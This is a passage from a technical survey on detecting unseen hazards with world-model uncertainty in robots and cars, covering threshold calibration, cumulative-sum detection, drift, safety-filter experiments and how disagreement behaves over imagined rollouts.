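With a higher threshold, the detector accepted 5 percentage points more of the safe states but caught 52 points fewer of the unsafe ones. With a lower threshold, it accepted 8 points fewer of the safe states and caught 1 point more of the unsafe ones. The calibrated threshold was therefore much better than the higher one and somewhat better than the lower one, unless misses are far worse than false alarms.

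The calibration used no information about the strips, so it worked well only because their scores happened to be far enough above those of familiar states. If the strips had scored 0.3 lower, the calibrated threshold and its guarantee would have been the same, but the monitor would probably have missed more than half of the unsafe states.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be set above the uncertainty expected in the most difficult part of a familiar task. Suppose a robot arm's uncertainty averages 1.0 while it grips an object and 0.2 while it moves through free space. A constant threshold of 1.6 may suit the grip, but it would miss an uncertainty of 0.8 in free space, which is four times the usual level there.

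Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, address this with a threshold that varies with time, calibrated on successful runs of robots that imitate human demonstrations. *Foresight* (2026) applies the same method to scores from a world model's latent states. It computes the mean score $\mu_t$ and a measure of spread $\sigma_t$ at each time step $t$, and then finds each calibration run's largest standardised excess,

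$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $s_t^{(i)}$ is the score of run $i$ at step $t$. If $\hat q$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these values, the threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$. With $\hat q = 3$ and spreads of 0.2 for the grip and 0.05 for free movement, the thresholds are 1.6 and 0.35, and the detector flags the score of 0.8.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that the method bounds the share of new successful runs with at least one false alarm, again assuming exchangeability. The mean and spread should be computed from different runs than the quantile, because a run used to compute the mean lies closer to it than a new run does. The level $\alpha$ applies to whole runs, not individual steps. In the tests by Rolland and colleagues, $\alpha = 0.05$ flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps, and $\alpha = 0.99$ flagged only 10% to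 15%.

The method works best when every run goes through the same phases at the same times. The car makes its tight turns at different moments in different drives, so the mean score at any step mixes turns with straight driving. Differences in run length cause another problem, as Rao and colleagues point out. Successful runs end when the task is complete, while failed runs continue until a time limit. To set a threshold for the late steps, engineers extend each successful run by repeating its last score, so the threshold there no longer reflects real behaviour.

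Huang and colleagues compared constant and varying thresholds. Varying thresholds produced fewer detections and false alarms with the wrist camera but more of both with the fixed camera, so neither kind of threshold was clearly better.

### Accumulating evidence over several steps

Moderately high scores over many steps can be stronger evidence than one very high score. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, adds up the excess:

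$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu_0 - k\big), \qquad S_0 = 0 .$$

Here $z_t$ is the score at step $t$, $\mu_0$ is the average familiar score, and $k$ now stands for a slack that absorbs small fluctuations. The detector raises a flag when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. Rao and colleagues set the slack to a quarter of the scores' standard deviation and calibrate the threshold on the highest $S_t$ in each successful run. The ranking argument still applies as long as $\mu_0$ and $k$ come from data other than the calibration runs.

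Suppose the car's scores in familiar areas average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so that the slack is 0.05. In an unfamiliar area, every score is 0.75. A threshold of 1.0 on single scores would never flag this area, but the sum grows by 0.20 per step and passes a threshold of 1.5 at the eighth step. A single noisy score of 1.2 in a familiar area would exceed the single-score threshold, but it adds only 0.65 to the sum, which then falls back toward zero.

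Accumulation delays the warning. Eight steps take 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 40 centimetres. In the earlier example, where the first flag came at $p_y = -0.4$, the car had only 0.2 seconds left to turn, so waiting for the sum would make the warning too late. Accumulation therefore works better for hazards that develop slowly than for those with a sharp point of no return.

Rao and colleagues describe a robot that lost its grip on a pitcher. The running sum of its uncertainty scores stayed near zero until the slip and crossed the threshold several decisions later. The score measures how sharply the robot's action generator changes course while producing an action, so it reflects uncertainty about what to do, not about the next state. When the robot misread an instruction and turned on the wrong burner, the score stayed low, so the sum did not build up.

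Nasvytis and colleagues scored each step by comparing an ensemble dynamics model's predictions with the outcome, then used CUSUM to accumulate the scores over time. In their simplest test, a stream of noise whose values become correlated over time, the single-step scores had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, and CUSUM's average detection delay was 200 steps, the value assigned to a missed anomaly. In a cart-and-pole simulation with severely altered actions, where the AUROC was 0.94, the average delay was 1.7 steps.

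A high AUROC did not always mean fast detection. In a simulated arm with the same kind of change, the AUROC was 0.95, but detection took 197 steps on average, nearly a full episode. One possible reason is that their version has no slack. Without it, a familiar episode whose scores stay slightly above average builds up a large sum, and the threshold has to be set above that sum.

### When the deployed system drifts

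Exchangeability fails when the deployed system no longer behaves as it did during calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as causes, and concludes that conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. A change in the robot's policy also breaks exchangeability, even if no hazard is nearby.

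Suppose 2% of the car's straight drives and 32% of its drives with tight turns exceed the threshold. If one calibration drive in ten contains a tight turn, the overall false-alarm rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 5\%$. If an updated policy made tight turns in half of its drives, the rate would rise to 17%, even with the same model, threshold and road. A smoother policy would lower the rate, but the threshold would be higher than necessary and could miss hazards that a new calibration would catch.

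Huang and colleagues calibrate the threshold on runs of the policy they intend to monitor rather than on the human demonstrations it learned from. The median peak score was 2% to 8% lower in the policy's successful runs than in the demonstrations, so a threshold set from the demonstrations would probably have been too high. More encouragingly, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that score profiles on successful runs were similar for tasks seen and unseen in training.

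Using the detector can break the assumption. Seo and colleagues' filter overrides actions, so the car follows different paths than it did in the calibration drives. They also apply the threshold to imagined transitions whose actions a learning algorithm selects, and the guarantee does not cover those transitions. They therefore claim a statistical assurance only for the detector, not for the whole safety filter.

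Ho and colleagues warn that without recalibration, thresholds based on earlier data can lead to wrong estimates of detection rates. The new calibration set should contain every recent run confirmed to be safe, even those the detector flagged. If the engineer keeps only unflagged runs, each recalibration lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. Including a run that came close to a hazard is more dangerous. With 19 runs, its score alone could set the new threshold, and the detector would then not flag the next approach to the same hazard.

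## What tests with a left-out hazard have found

Calibration limits how often a detector flags familiar transitions, but only a test with a left-out hazard shows how often it flags an unseen hazard. The clearest example is Seo and colleagues' car task with the two strips. The task tests a complete safety filter, UNISafe, so the results depend on both the uncertainty estimates and how the filter uses them.

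### How the filter works

The filter consists of a value function, which estimates how close the system will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can, and a fallback policy, which supplies the safest action. Both start from a safety margin for each predicted state,

$$m = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}.$$

Here $\ell(z)$ comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures and is negative when the latent state $z$ is a known failure. The uncertainty of the transition into that state is $u$, the calibrated threshold is $\epsilon$, and $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. The margin is therefore negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The value of a state is

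$$V = \min\{m,\; \max_a V'_a\},$$

where $V'_a$ is the value of the state that the model predicts after action $a$.

Suppose the car is in a familiar place with a margin of 0.4, but turning left, turning right and going straight lead to states with values of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The car's current value is then −0.1, so the filter treats the state as unsafe although nothing has gone wrong yet. Repeating the calculation extends the negative values back from the edge of the strip to the last point at which the car can still turn.

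Seo and colleagues use reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts to approximate the value function, with rollouts of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for a robot arm. In operation, the filter replaces a proposed action with the fallback if the action's uncertainty exceeds the threshold or the next state's value is too low. They also describe a version that halts and asks for human help when even the fallback action is too uncertain.

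### Six uncertainty scores on the same car

For the two-strip task, they trained six filters, each with a different uncertainty score, and calibrated all the thresholds on the same held-out drives. They then compared each filter's classifications with the true set of unsafe states, which includes states where the car can no longer avoid a strip.

| Uncertainty score | Unsafe states detected | Safe states accepted | Balanced accuracy | Runs kept safe |
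|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence (JRD) of a separate ensemble | 95.1% | 93.1% | 0.941 | 96.7% |
| Variance of the means of a separate ensemble | 97.2% | 88.8% | 0.930 | 93.8% |
| Variance of the means when the world model's own dynamics form the ensemble | 97.6% | 84.6% | 0.911 | 92.5% |
| Density of latent state and action | 87.7% | 98.1% | 0.929 | 76.9% |
| Largest noise variance that any member predicts | 88.1% | 78.5% | 0.834 | 79.0% |
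| Density of latent state alone | 56.2% | 99.3% | 0.778 | 64.0% |

All three measures of ensemble disagreement detected at least 95% of the unsafe states and kept more than 92% of runs safe. Choosing among them mattered much less than choosing between disagreement and the other scores. The JRD filter kept more runs safe than the variance filter although it missed slightly more unsafe states, so the two probably differ in their fallback policies or in which states they missed. They also differ in training as well as formula, because the variance filter's ensemble members were trained to predict only a mean.

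Density over latent states alone missed 44% of the unsafe states, while density over state and action together missed 12%. The state-only filter probably missed so many because the model predicts familiar states when the true state is unsafe, as when the imagined car jumped to a safe spot. This filter accepted 99.3% of safe states, which contradicts the explanation in the paper's appendix that it performed poorly because it often rejected them.

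The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so the small differences near the top of the table are hard to interpret.

### When a few examples of the hazard are available

In the version of the car task with an obstacle in the middle, Seo and colleagues also varied the number of random drives added to the expert ones, from 0 to 1,000. With no random drives, a filter that relies only on known failures had no failures to learn from, so its balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. A filter that also used uncertainty reached 0.84.

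That is well below the 0.94 for the strips, although the hazard is missing from the data in both cases. This may be because the expert drives surround the obstacle, so the networks interpolate across it and may disagree less than they do beyond the edge of the data.

A few examples of unsafe states greatly improved accuracy. With ten random drives, only 0.6% of the data was in unsafe states, but accuracy rose to 0.79 without uncertainty and 0.93 with it. With 500 random drives, the unsafe share was 8.9% and accuracy was 0.97 with or without uncertainty.

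The benefit of using uncertainty also depends on where the car starts. With 50 random drives, the filter without uncertainty misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the filter with uncertainty. Yet averaged over about 10,000 starting states from which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the two filters performed almost equally, keeping the car safe in 98% and 97% of runs. In 181 difficult starts with the car pointing towards the obstacle, using uncertainty raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82%.

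### Pulling a block from a stack

In the simulated block task, most of the filters were trained on 3,000 trajectories that included failures, so only the version trained on successful runs left the hazard out completely. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden | Failures among finished runs |
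|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| Uncertainty, trained on safe data only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% | 28% |
| Known failures and predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% | 28% |
| Known failures and density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% | 27% |
| Known failures and variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% | 25% |
| Known failures and JRD | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% | 22% |

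The safe-data-only version reduced failures from 41% to 28% and left almost no tasks unfinished. The paper describes this as limited effectiveness, and 28% is too high for a safety system. However, this version had only 1,500 training trajectories, and it did about as well as the filter that had failure labels but no uncertainty, which had a 30% failure rate. Combining failure labels with uncertainty cut failures to 20%.

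The variance-based filter had the lowest failure rate, at 18%, but it overrode half of the policy's actions and left 28% of tasks unfinished. The robot completed fewer tasks with this filter than with no filter. Its failure rate was two points lower than with the JRD filter, a gap about as large as chance could produce with 1,000 runs each. Among the runs that finished, the JRD filter failed less often.

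Frequent intervention does not by itself prevent failures. Seo and colleagues also adapted COMBO, a method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. The adapted version overrode 55% of actions, but the robot still failed in 41% of runs.

The safe-data-only filter did less well when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. It reduced failures only from 52% to 46%, although it overrode half of the actions. The filter that combined known failures with the JRD reduced them to 22%. The researchers then replaced the robot's policy with one that imitates 200 safe demonstrations. With this policy and the ordinary blocks, the filter that used only labelled failures raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. The safe-data-only filter lowered it to 38%, and the JRD filter lowered it to 15% but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

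### A real Jenga tower

For the real-robot test, Seo and colleagues trained on 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays when the filter used only known failures, and in 8% when it also used uncertainty. They had given the filter without uncertainty a larger safety margin so that it would intervene more readily.

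The replays probably exaggerate the benefit. Recorded actions do not adjust to what happens, so any override changes the effect of the later actions and may prevent the collapse by accident. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened more than twice as often as the other filter, which gave it more chances to do this. A third filter that intervened equally often, but at random, would show how much of the improvement comes from interruption alone.

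The experiment replayed only failures, so it does not measure false alarms. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could still tilt and pull blocks freely with the filter on. The robot also kept working when the target block had a new colour, because the uncertainty stayed below the threshold, but it halted when the scene looked very different from training. Each of these results is a single example.

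### Earlier work on collision predictors

Earlier systems estimated the uncertainty of a collision predictor, a network that outputs the probability that a planned series of actions will end in a crash. Unlike a dynamics model, it does not predict the next state. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained one for a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car, using camera images and treating the vehicle's own dynamics as known. They raise the predicted probability when the predictor is uncertain:

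$$\tilde P = L\!\left(\mathbb{E}[f]+\lambda\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the network's output before the logistic function $L$ turns it into a probability, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. The mean and variance are taken over the outputs of several networks trained on resampled data, each run with dropout. The penalty for a collision grows with the square of the speed, so the vehicle slows down where the predictor is uncertain.

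The variance has to be computed from $f$, the network's output before it is converted to a probability, because disagreement between networks barely shows in probabilities near zero. If two networks output −10 and −4, their probabilities are 0.00005 and 0.018, which differ by less than 0.02.

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty carried information or merely slowed the vehicle everywhere, by replacing it with a constant in simulation. Small constants gave no safety benefit, and a large one made flight safer but greatly reduced task performance. The uncertainty-based penalty offered a better trade-off, so it must have responded to the surroundings. On the real car, the penalty led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second with similar task performance, but the researchers ran each setting only twice. The vehicles also learned from their own collisions, so the hazard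 was not fully unseen.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) describes a similar predictor for a vehicle among pedestrians. In its simplest test, the obstacle was always on the vehicle's right during training. When the obstacle appeared on the left, the network's predictions were unreliable, but its uncertainty was high for actions that led towards the obstacle.

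In a fuller simulation, they trained five recurrent networks with one moving obstacle and changed the observations at test time. The total variance over all candidate actions was 0.36 in the training conditions. It rose to 0.82 with sensor noise, 1.37 with the obstacle's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of observations missing and 2.41 with the obstacle's position hidden. Taking the uncertainty into account reduced collisions in every altered condition except missing observations. Uncertainty was higher there than with noise or hidden velocity, so the size of the increase did not predict the benefit.

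All four changes affect the sensors, but the paper's motivating example is a pedestrian who behaves in a new way. Lütjens and colleagues tested this by training with cooperative pedestrians and then introducing uncooperative ones, and the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because distant cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty. Their score may also have contributed, because it uses the variance of the probabilities themselves, which can hide disagreement when the probabilities are near zero.

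### Ensembles of policies and value functions

Kenton and colleagues tested agents in environments withheld from training, but without a dynamics model. After training on 1,000 grid worlds of five by five cells, an agent guided by a single network that estimates the value of each action still moved into lava on new maps. Averaging nine such networks reduced these catastrophes. In one example, one of the nine networks would have moved the agent into the lava, but the average avoided it. A separate classifier that blocked dangerous actions also reduced catastrophes.

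This improvement comes from averaging out the individual networks' errors. The agent did not use the networks' disagreement as a warning, so the grid-world result is weak evidence that uncertainty detects hazards.

In the video game CoinRun, combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A second test used the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates to predict when the agent would fall into lava. With ten training levels, adding the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or with 25 training levels. The standard deviation was therefore most useful when the agent was already in mid-air and could no longer avoid the lava.

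### Earlier tests with learned dynamics

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a dynamics model on 45 minutes of recorded motorway traffic, then used it to train a driving policy without collecting more data. One version of the policy minimised only the predicted penalty for getting close to other cars or leaving the lane. Another also minimised the model's uncertainty, measured as the variance of its predictions under dropout.

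With the same deterministic model, the policy without the uncertainty penalty never reached the end of the road segment, while the policy with the penalty succeeded in 69.1% of runs. The best variant, which used a stochastic model, succeeded in 74.8%. A policy of doing nothing, which kept the car's speed and direction constant, succeeded in 16.2%.

The policy without the penalty had learned to exploit the model's errors. In one comparison, its predicted cost was 0.05, lower than the penalised policy's 0.13, but its uncertainty was 1,081, compared with 0.4 for the penalised policy. This is strong evidence that dropout uncertainty can identify states where a planner's predictions are too optimistic, but weaker evidence that it can detect hazards, because the study did not measure whether uncertainty rose before crashes. A policy trained to stay close to the recorded drivers' trajectories succeeded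 in 63.7% of runs, so much of the benefit may come from staying near familiar driving. The other cars also followed their recordings and could not react to the controlled car.

The same approach worked less well on the block task. Seo and colleagues trained a policy with a penalty on ensemble disagreement, and it failed in 63% of runs. Adding their filter cut the failure rate to 26% but left a third of the tasks unfinished. Without any penalty, the policy learned nothing useful, which agrees with the driving result.

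*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, which combines an ensemble dynamics model with a predictor of catastrophes. The agent first trains in varied simulations where catastrophes do no harm, then has to adapt to a new system, such as a wider car or a longer pole to balance. It has therefore already met the kind of danger it faces there.

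To be cautious, CARL can either avoid low rewards, by judging a plan on the average reward of the worst half of its predicted outcomes, or penalize the plan according to how many ensemble members predict a catastrophe. The catastrophe penalty usually worked better. With it, a simulated running robot with a newly disabled front foot earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 when it adapted without caution and 750 when it avoided low rewards. For a robot hand that rotates two balls, the catastrophe penalty led to fewer drops than no caution at every ball size tested, while avoiding low rewards led to more.

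Even with this method, an agent trained on poles between 0.4 and 0.8 units long ended nearly every attempt to balance one of 1.5 units or more in a catastrophe, and caution only delayed it. Knowing which outcomes are dangerous made the uncertainty more useful, but it did not give the agent a safe action when none was available.

### Uncertainty against observed outcomes

Two 2026 studies of robot failure detection compare a model's uncertainty before a step with its error afterwards, and they reach opposite conclusions. Both train only on successful runs, so the model's data contains no failures.

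Huang and colleagues tested 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks that resemble surgery. They used one world model to compute three scores for the wrist camera. The spread of 16 sampled predictions detected 4.1% of failures, and the distance between the observed outcome and a single prediction detected 19.7%. Their own score detected 95.6%, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs.

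That score also uses the observed outcome. The world model transforms random noise into a prediction, and the score is computed by reversing that transformation to find the noise that would have produced the outcome the camera recorded. Surprising outcomes correspond to extreme noise values. In effect, the score is a prediction residual that, unlike a plain distance, allows for the normal variation between successful runs.

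Calibration does not explain the gap. When the researchers chose thresholds afterwards to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs for each task, the three detection rates were 6.9%, 29.1% and 96.9%. The kind of failure matters more:

- When an object started in an unfamiliar place, the spread of predictions detected 6 of 20 failures. Random network distillation detected 15, and the new score detected all 20.
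- When a needle slipped in the robot's grip, the spread, the plain distance and random network distillation all detected none of 20 failures, while the new score again detected all of them.

The price is a later warning. The new score raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* found uncertainty slightly better than prediction error at detecting failures in a two-armed robot that handles cables. The uncertainty score classified 92.0% of runs correctly, against 87.9% for prediction error. For failed runs alone, the figures were 95.1% and 87.5%. The test set had only 7 successful and 9 failed runs, so one run changes overall accuracy by about 6 percentage points, which is more than the overall difference between the two methods.

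The failures may also have been easier to anticipate. In one run, uncertainty rose quickly when the robot began the unfamiliar movement of unplugging a cable that was already in place, before it dropped the cable. Uncertainty also rose during abandoned attempts to grip a cable, which were rare in the training data but harmless.

The uncertainty scores in both studies measure the spread of a single model's predictions, and much of that spread can be aleatoric. Neither study tested ensemble disagreement about the next state. The surgical results therefore strongly support checking outcomes after each step, but they do not show that an ensemble would have missed the same failures.

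### From simple tasks to visual ones

The tests differ in what they leave out and in which model supplies the uncertainty, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

| Test | Source of uncertainty | Missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, car with strips | Dynamics model | The whole hazard | 95% of unsafe states detected |
| Seo and colleagues, blocks with safe data only | Dynamics model | All failures | Failures fell from 41% to 28% |
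| Kahn and colleagues | Collision predictor | Nothing by design, as training includes collisions | 13% fewer fast crashes on the real car |
| Lütjens and colleagues, obstacle on the left | Collision predictor | Obstacles on that side | Uncertainty rose |
| Lütjens and colleagues, uncooperative pedestrians | Collision predictor | That behaviour | No significant rise |
| Kenton and colleagues, CoinRun | Value functions | New levels, with known lava | Helped to predict a fall one step ahead |
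| Henaff and colleagues | Dynamics model | Driving unlike the recorded traffic | Success rose from 0% to 69% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dynamics model and catastrophe predictor | New systems, with known dangers | Usually fewer catastrophes |
| Huang and colleagues | Dynamics model | All failures | Spread of predictions detected 4% |
| *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* | Dynamics model | All failures | Predicted spread detected 95% |

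Uncertainty worked best when the hazard filled a region that the data clearly left empty and the system had only a few underlying dimensions, as with the strips or the obstacle on the left. The car's images vary with only three numbers, so 1,000 drives can cover most of the safe states. An arm that handles loose blocks has far more safe movements than any dataset contains, so a detector that flags unfamiliar movements will also flag many safe ones. Camera input alone does not explain the weaker results for robot arms, because the car's model also works from images.

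The choice of estimator mattered more for visual manipulation than for the car. Replacing the JRD with the variance of the means changed balanced accuracy by about one percentage point for the car, but raised the share of unfinished tasks from 8% to 28% for the blocks.

In both settings, uncertainty was most useful when combined with some knowledge of the hazard. Ten random drives raised the accuracy for the car's obstacle from 0.84 to 0.93, and data that included failures helped to reduce the robot arm's failure rate from 28% to 20%. In the clearest misses (the uncooperative pedestrians and the slipping needle), the situation looked familiar beforehand, and only what happened next was new.

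## How the signal behaves over imagined rollouts

Uncertainty about the next step alone usually gives a warning too late. The car has to turn at least 0.8 metres, or 16 steps, before the upper strip to avoid it. At that point, the next transition still resembles the training data, so its uncertainty is rightly low. To detect the danger in time, a planner has to predict at least 16 steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the model, and the uncertainty has to remain informative throughout this imagined rollout.

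Eisele and colleagues build the look-ahead into their safety filter. They train it on imagined rollouts that end when the system fails or the model becomes too uncertain. Each step before the end earns a reward of 1, and the end itself costs $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A rollout that lasts $k$ steps is therefore worth

$$Q = \frac{1-2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

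so the filter can convert the value of a state into a remaining time. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a value of zero corresponds to about 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds for the car. That time is only as good as the model's predictions over those steps.

### How errors compound

Let $e_t$ be the error after $t$ imagined steps and $\varepsilon$ the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let $L$ be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Each step stretches the existing error and adds a new one, so $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$. Starting from no error, this gives

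$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

after $H$ steps, or $H\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of bound to Asadi and colleagues (2018), and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a version for latent models. With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound after 20 steps is 9 millimetres for $L = 0.9$, 20 for $L = 1$ and 57 for $L = 1.1$.

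If the car's model misjudges the heading by one degree at every step, the heading is off by 16 degrees after 16 steps and the position by about 10 centimetres. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the system's own dynamics influence the shape and size of long-horizon errors more than any other factor they studied. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes long rollouts as especially brittle in tasks with rich images and many contacts. In Jenga, a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the tower falls, so no modest value of $L$ describes the system.

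### Ensembles that predict physical states

When an ensemble predicts physical quantities such as positions and speeds, its disagreement usually gives some warning of these errors. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, trained an ensemble on pendulum data that trace a spiral in a two-dimensional state space. Disagreement and model error were both low near the spiral and higher away from it. When a rollout in such a model moves away from the training data, the members' predictions diverge, the next state is likely to be even less familiar, and disagreement grows with the error.

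Berger and colleagues show an example with a simulated running robot, in which a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. They chose that rollout for its high average uncertainty, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

Disagreement can also be higher later in a rollout when the model is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained such a network on 45 physical measurements from a simulated four-legged robot. Early in training, the disagreement among its five output heads averaged 0.081 two steps into a rollout and 0.133 eight steps in, so a recurrent memory does not by itself make disagreement fall.

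### The recurrent state space model

The recurrent state space model (RSSM) is a latent world model that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019 and later used in Dreamer, a family of algorithms that train a policy inside imagined rollouts. Berger and colleagues count the safety filter of Seo and colleagues among the methods based on it. The version that Berger and colleagues tested has a latent state in two parts: a deterministic vector of 200 numbers, which serves as memory, and a random vector of 30 numbers. Four components work on this state:

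- The transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
- The representation model estimates the same state, but also uses the new camera image.
- The observation model reconstructs the image from the latent state.
- The reward model predicts the reward from the latent state.

The model is trained to reconstruct images and rewards accurately, with a penalty for differences between the outputs of its transition and representation models. This penalty matters because there are no camera images during imagination. The transition model has to predict the latent state without them, and nothing corrects that state if it drifts away from the real one.

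Berger and colleagues compared this kind of imagined rollout with what they call a posterior-informed rollout. There, the transition model still predicts each next state, but it starts each prediction from a latent state that the representation model has just updated with a real image. The comparison therefore separates one-step errors from accumulated ones.

### Disagreement falls while the error grows

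The experiment covered four simulated control tasks, in which a cart swings up a pole, a cheetah-like robot runs, a one-legged robot hops, and a two-legged robot runs. For each task, the researchers trained five models from different random seeds and gave each model an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. They tested the ordinary RSSM and a variant whose random part consists of 32 discrete variables.

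They also trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state. To measure the error of a 50-step rollout, they ran the same actions in the simulator and took the mean absolute difference between the predicted and true positions. Adding the decoder barely affected how well the agents learned their tasks.

In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low and steady while the error in body position grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the familiar level, but the error kept growing. When the model received real images at every step, the error stayed small in runs from familiar states. In runs from unfamiliar states, it started high and then shrank. Both versions of the model behaved this way.

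A detector that checked only the later part of an imagined rollout would therefore find nothing unusual, even though the predictions there are the least accurate.

Over rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the predicted rewards were systematically higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator. When the model received real images at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. A planner that relies on the imagined rewards would favour some plans only because the model overestimates their rewards. As Wang and colleagues point out, a policy trained in imagination can keep the model's biases even if it no longer uses the model.

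Learned models can also be too pessimistic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) describes a latent driving model that assigned too much probability to extreme negative rewards, and so overestimated collisions and departures from the road. This bias would cause unnecessary caution rather than missed hazards.

### The attractor explanation

Berger and colleagues propose that imagined rollouts drift towards attractors in the latent dynamics, regions well covered by the training data, even when the real system goes elsewhere. The ensemble's predictions agree in these regions because of that coverage. The agents collected most of their training data with their own improving policies, so these regions are also likely to have high reward, which would explain the optimism.

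For example, suppose the training data for a one-dimensional system lie around $z = 0$ and disagreement is proportional to the distance from there. The real system starts at $z = 1$ and stays put, but the model predicts $z' = 0.8z$. After one step, the error is 0.2 and disagreement has fallen to 80% of its starting value. After ten steps, the error is 0.89 and disagreement is down to 11%. The error stays within the bound given earlier, which is 1 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $L = 0.8$. A model that pulls states together keeps errors bounded, but it also removes the disagreement that would show the rollout began in an unfamiliar state.

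In Seo and colleagues' work, an imagined car jumped out of the failure region to a safe spot. This looks like an extreme case of a rollout returning to familiar states, since the return takes a single step.

The evidence for attractors is partly qualitative. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions, drew the average direction of movement at each point and overlaid individual rollouts. They used only the best-performing training run for each task, and they describe the plots as observations, not definitive findings. They suspect the way the model learns to compress images causes the drift, but they have not tested this.

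The choice of starting states is another weakness, because Berger and colleagues picked the unfamiliar ones for their high disagreement. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, so later scores would tend to be lower even without an attractor. Selection cannot explain the rollouts from familiar states, which began with the lowest scores. Chance alone would make their later scores rise, yet disagreement stayed low as the error grew. I find this half of the result more convincing. The experiment also did not leave out any hazard.

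Not all latent models behave like this. In a model built on fixed image features, Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, although it became much worse at ranking errors.

### Ranking errors far from the data

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested how well disagreement among five predictors ranks their errors, both near the training data and far from it. The predictors were initialised separately and modelled a simulated running robot using features from DINOv2, a frozen image network. Error was the distance between predicted and actual future features.

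The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719) when the states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080) when they came from random behaviour. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the prediction with the larger error also has the larger disagreement in about 74% of pairs for the trained policy and 51% for random behaviour, compared with 50% expected by chance.

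A further test varied the starting state and the subsequent actions separately. The correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data. This is a problem for planners, which may consider unusual actions even from an ordinary state.

These results mean that when a hazard is far from the data, disagreement may not show which of several unfamiliar plans has the least reliable prediction. It could still be useful for flagging unfamiliar transitions. If they all scored above every familiar transition, a threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, even if the scores within the unfamiliar group were in random order. The danger is greatest when a planner must choose among plans that all enter unfamiliar territory, because the lowest score there is weak evidence of a small error.

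Vakalis also found signs of drift towards familiar states. The predicted outcomes of different actions were closer together than the real outcomes and nearer to the training data. The stricter combined test that Vakalis had specified in advance did not confirm an attractor.

The same predictors underestimated the effects of actions. A readout of the robot's speed explained about 39% of the variation in the effects of different actions when applied to real outcomes, but at most 6% when applied to predicted ones. A planner using such a model might give similar scores to steering towards a hazard and steering away from it.

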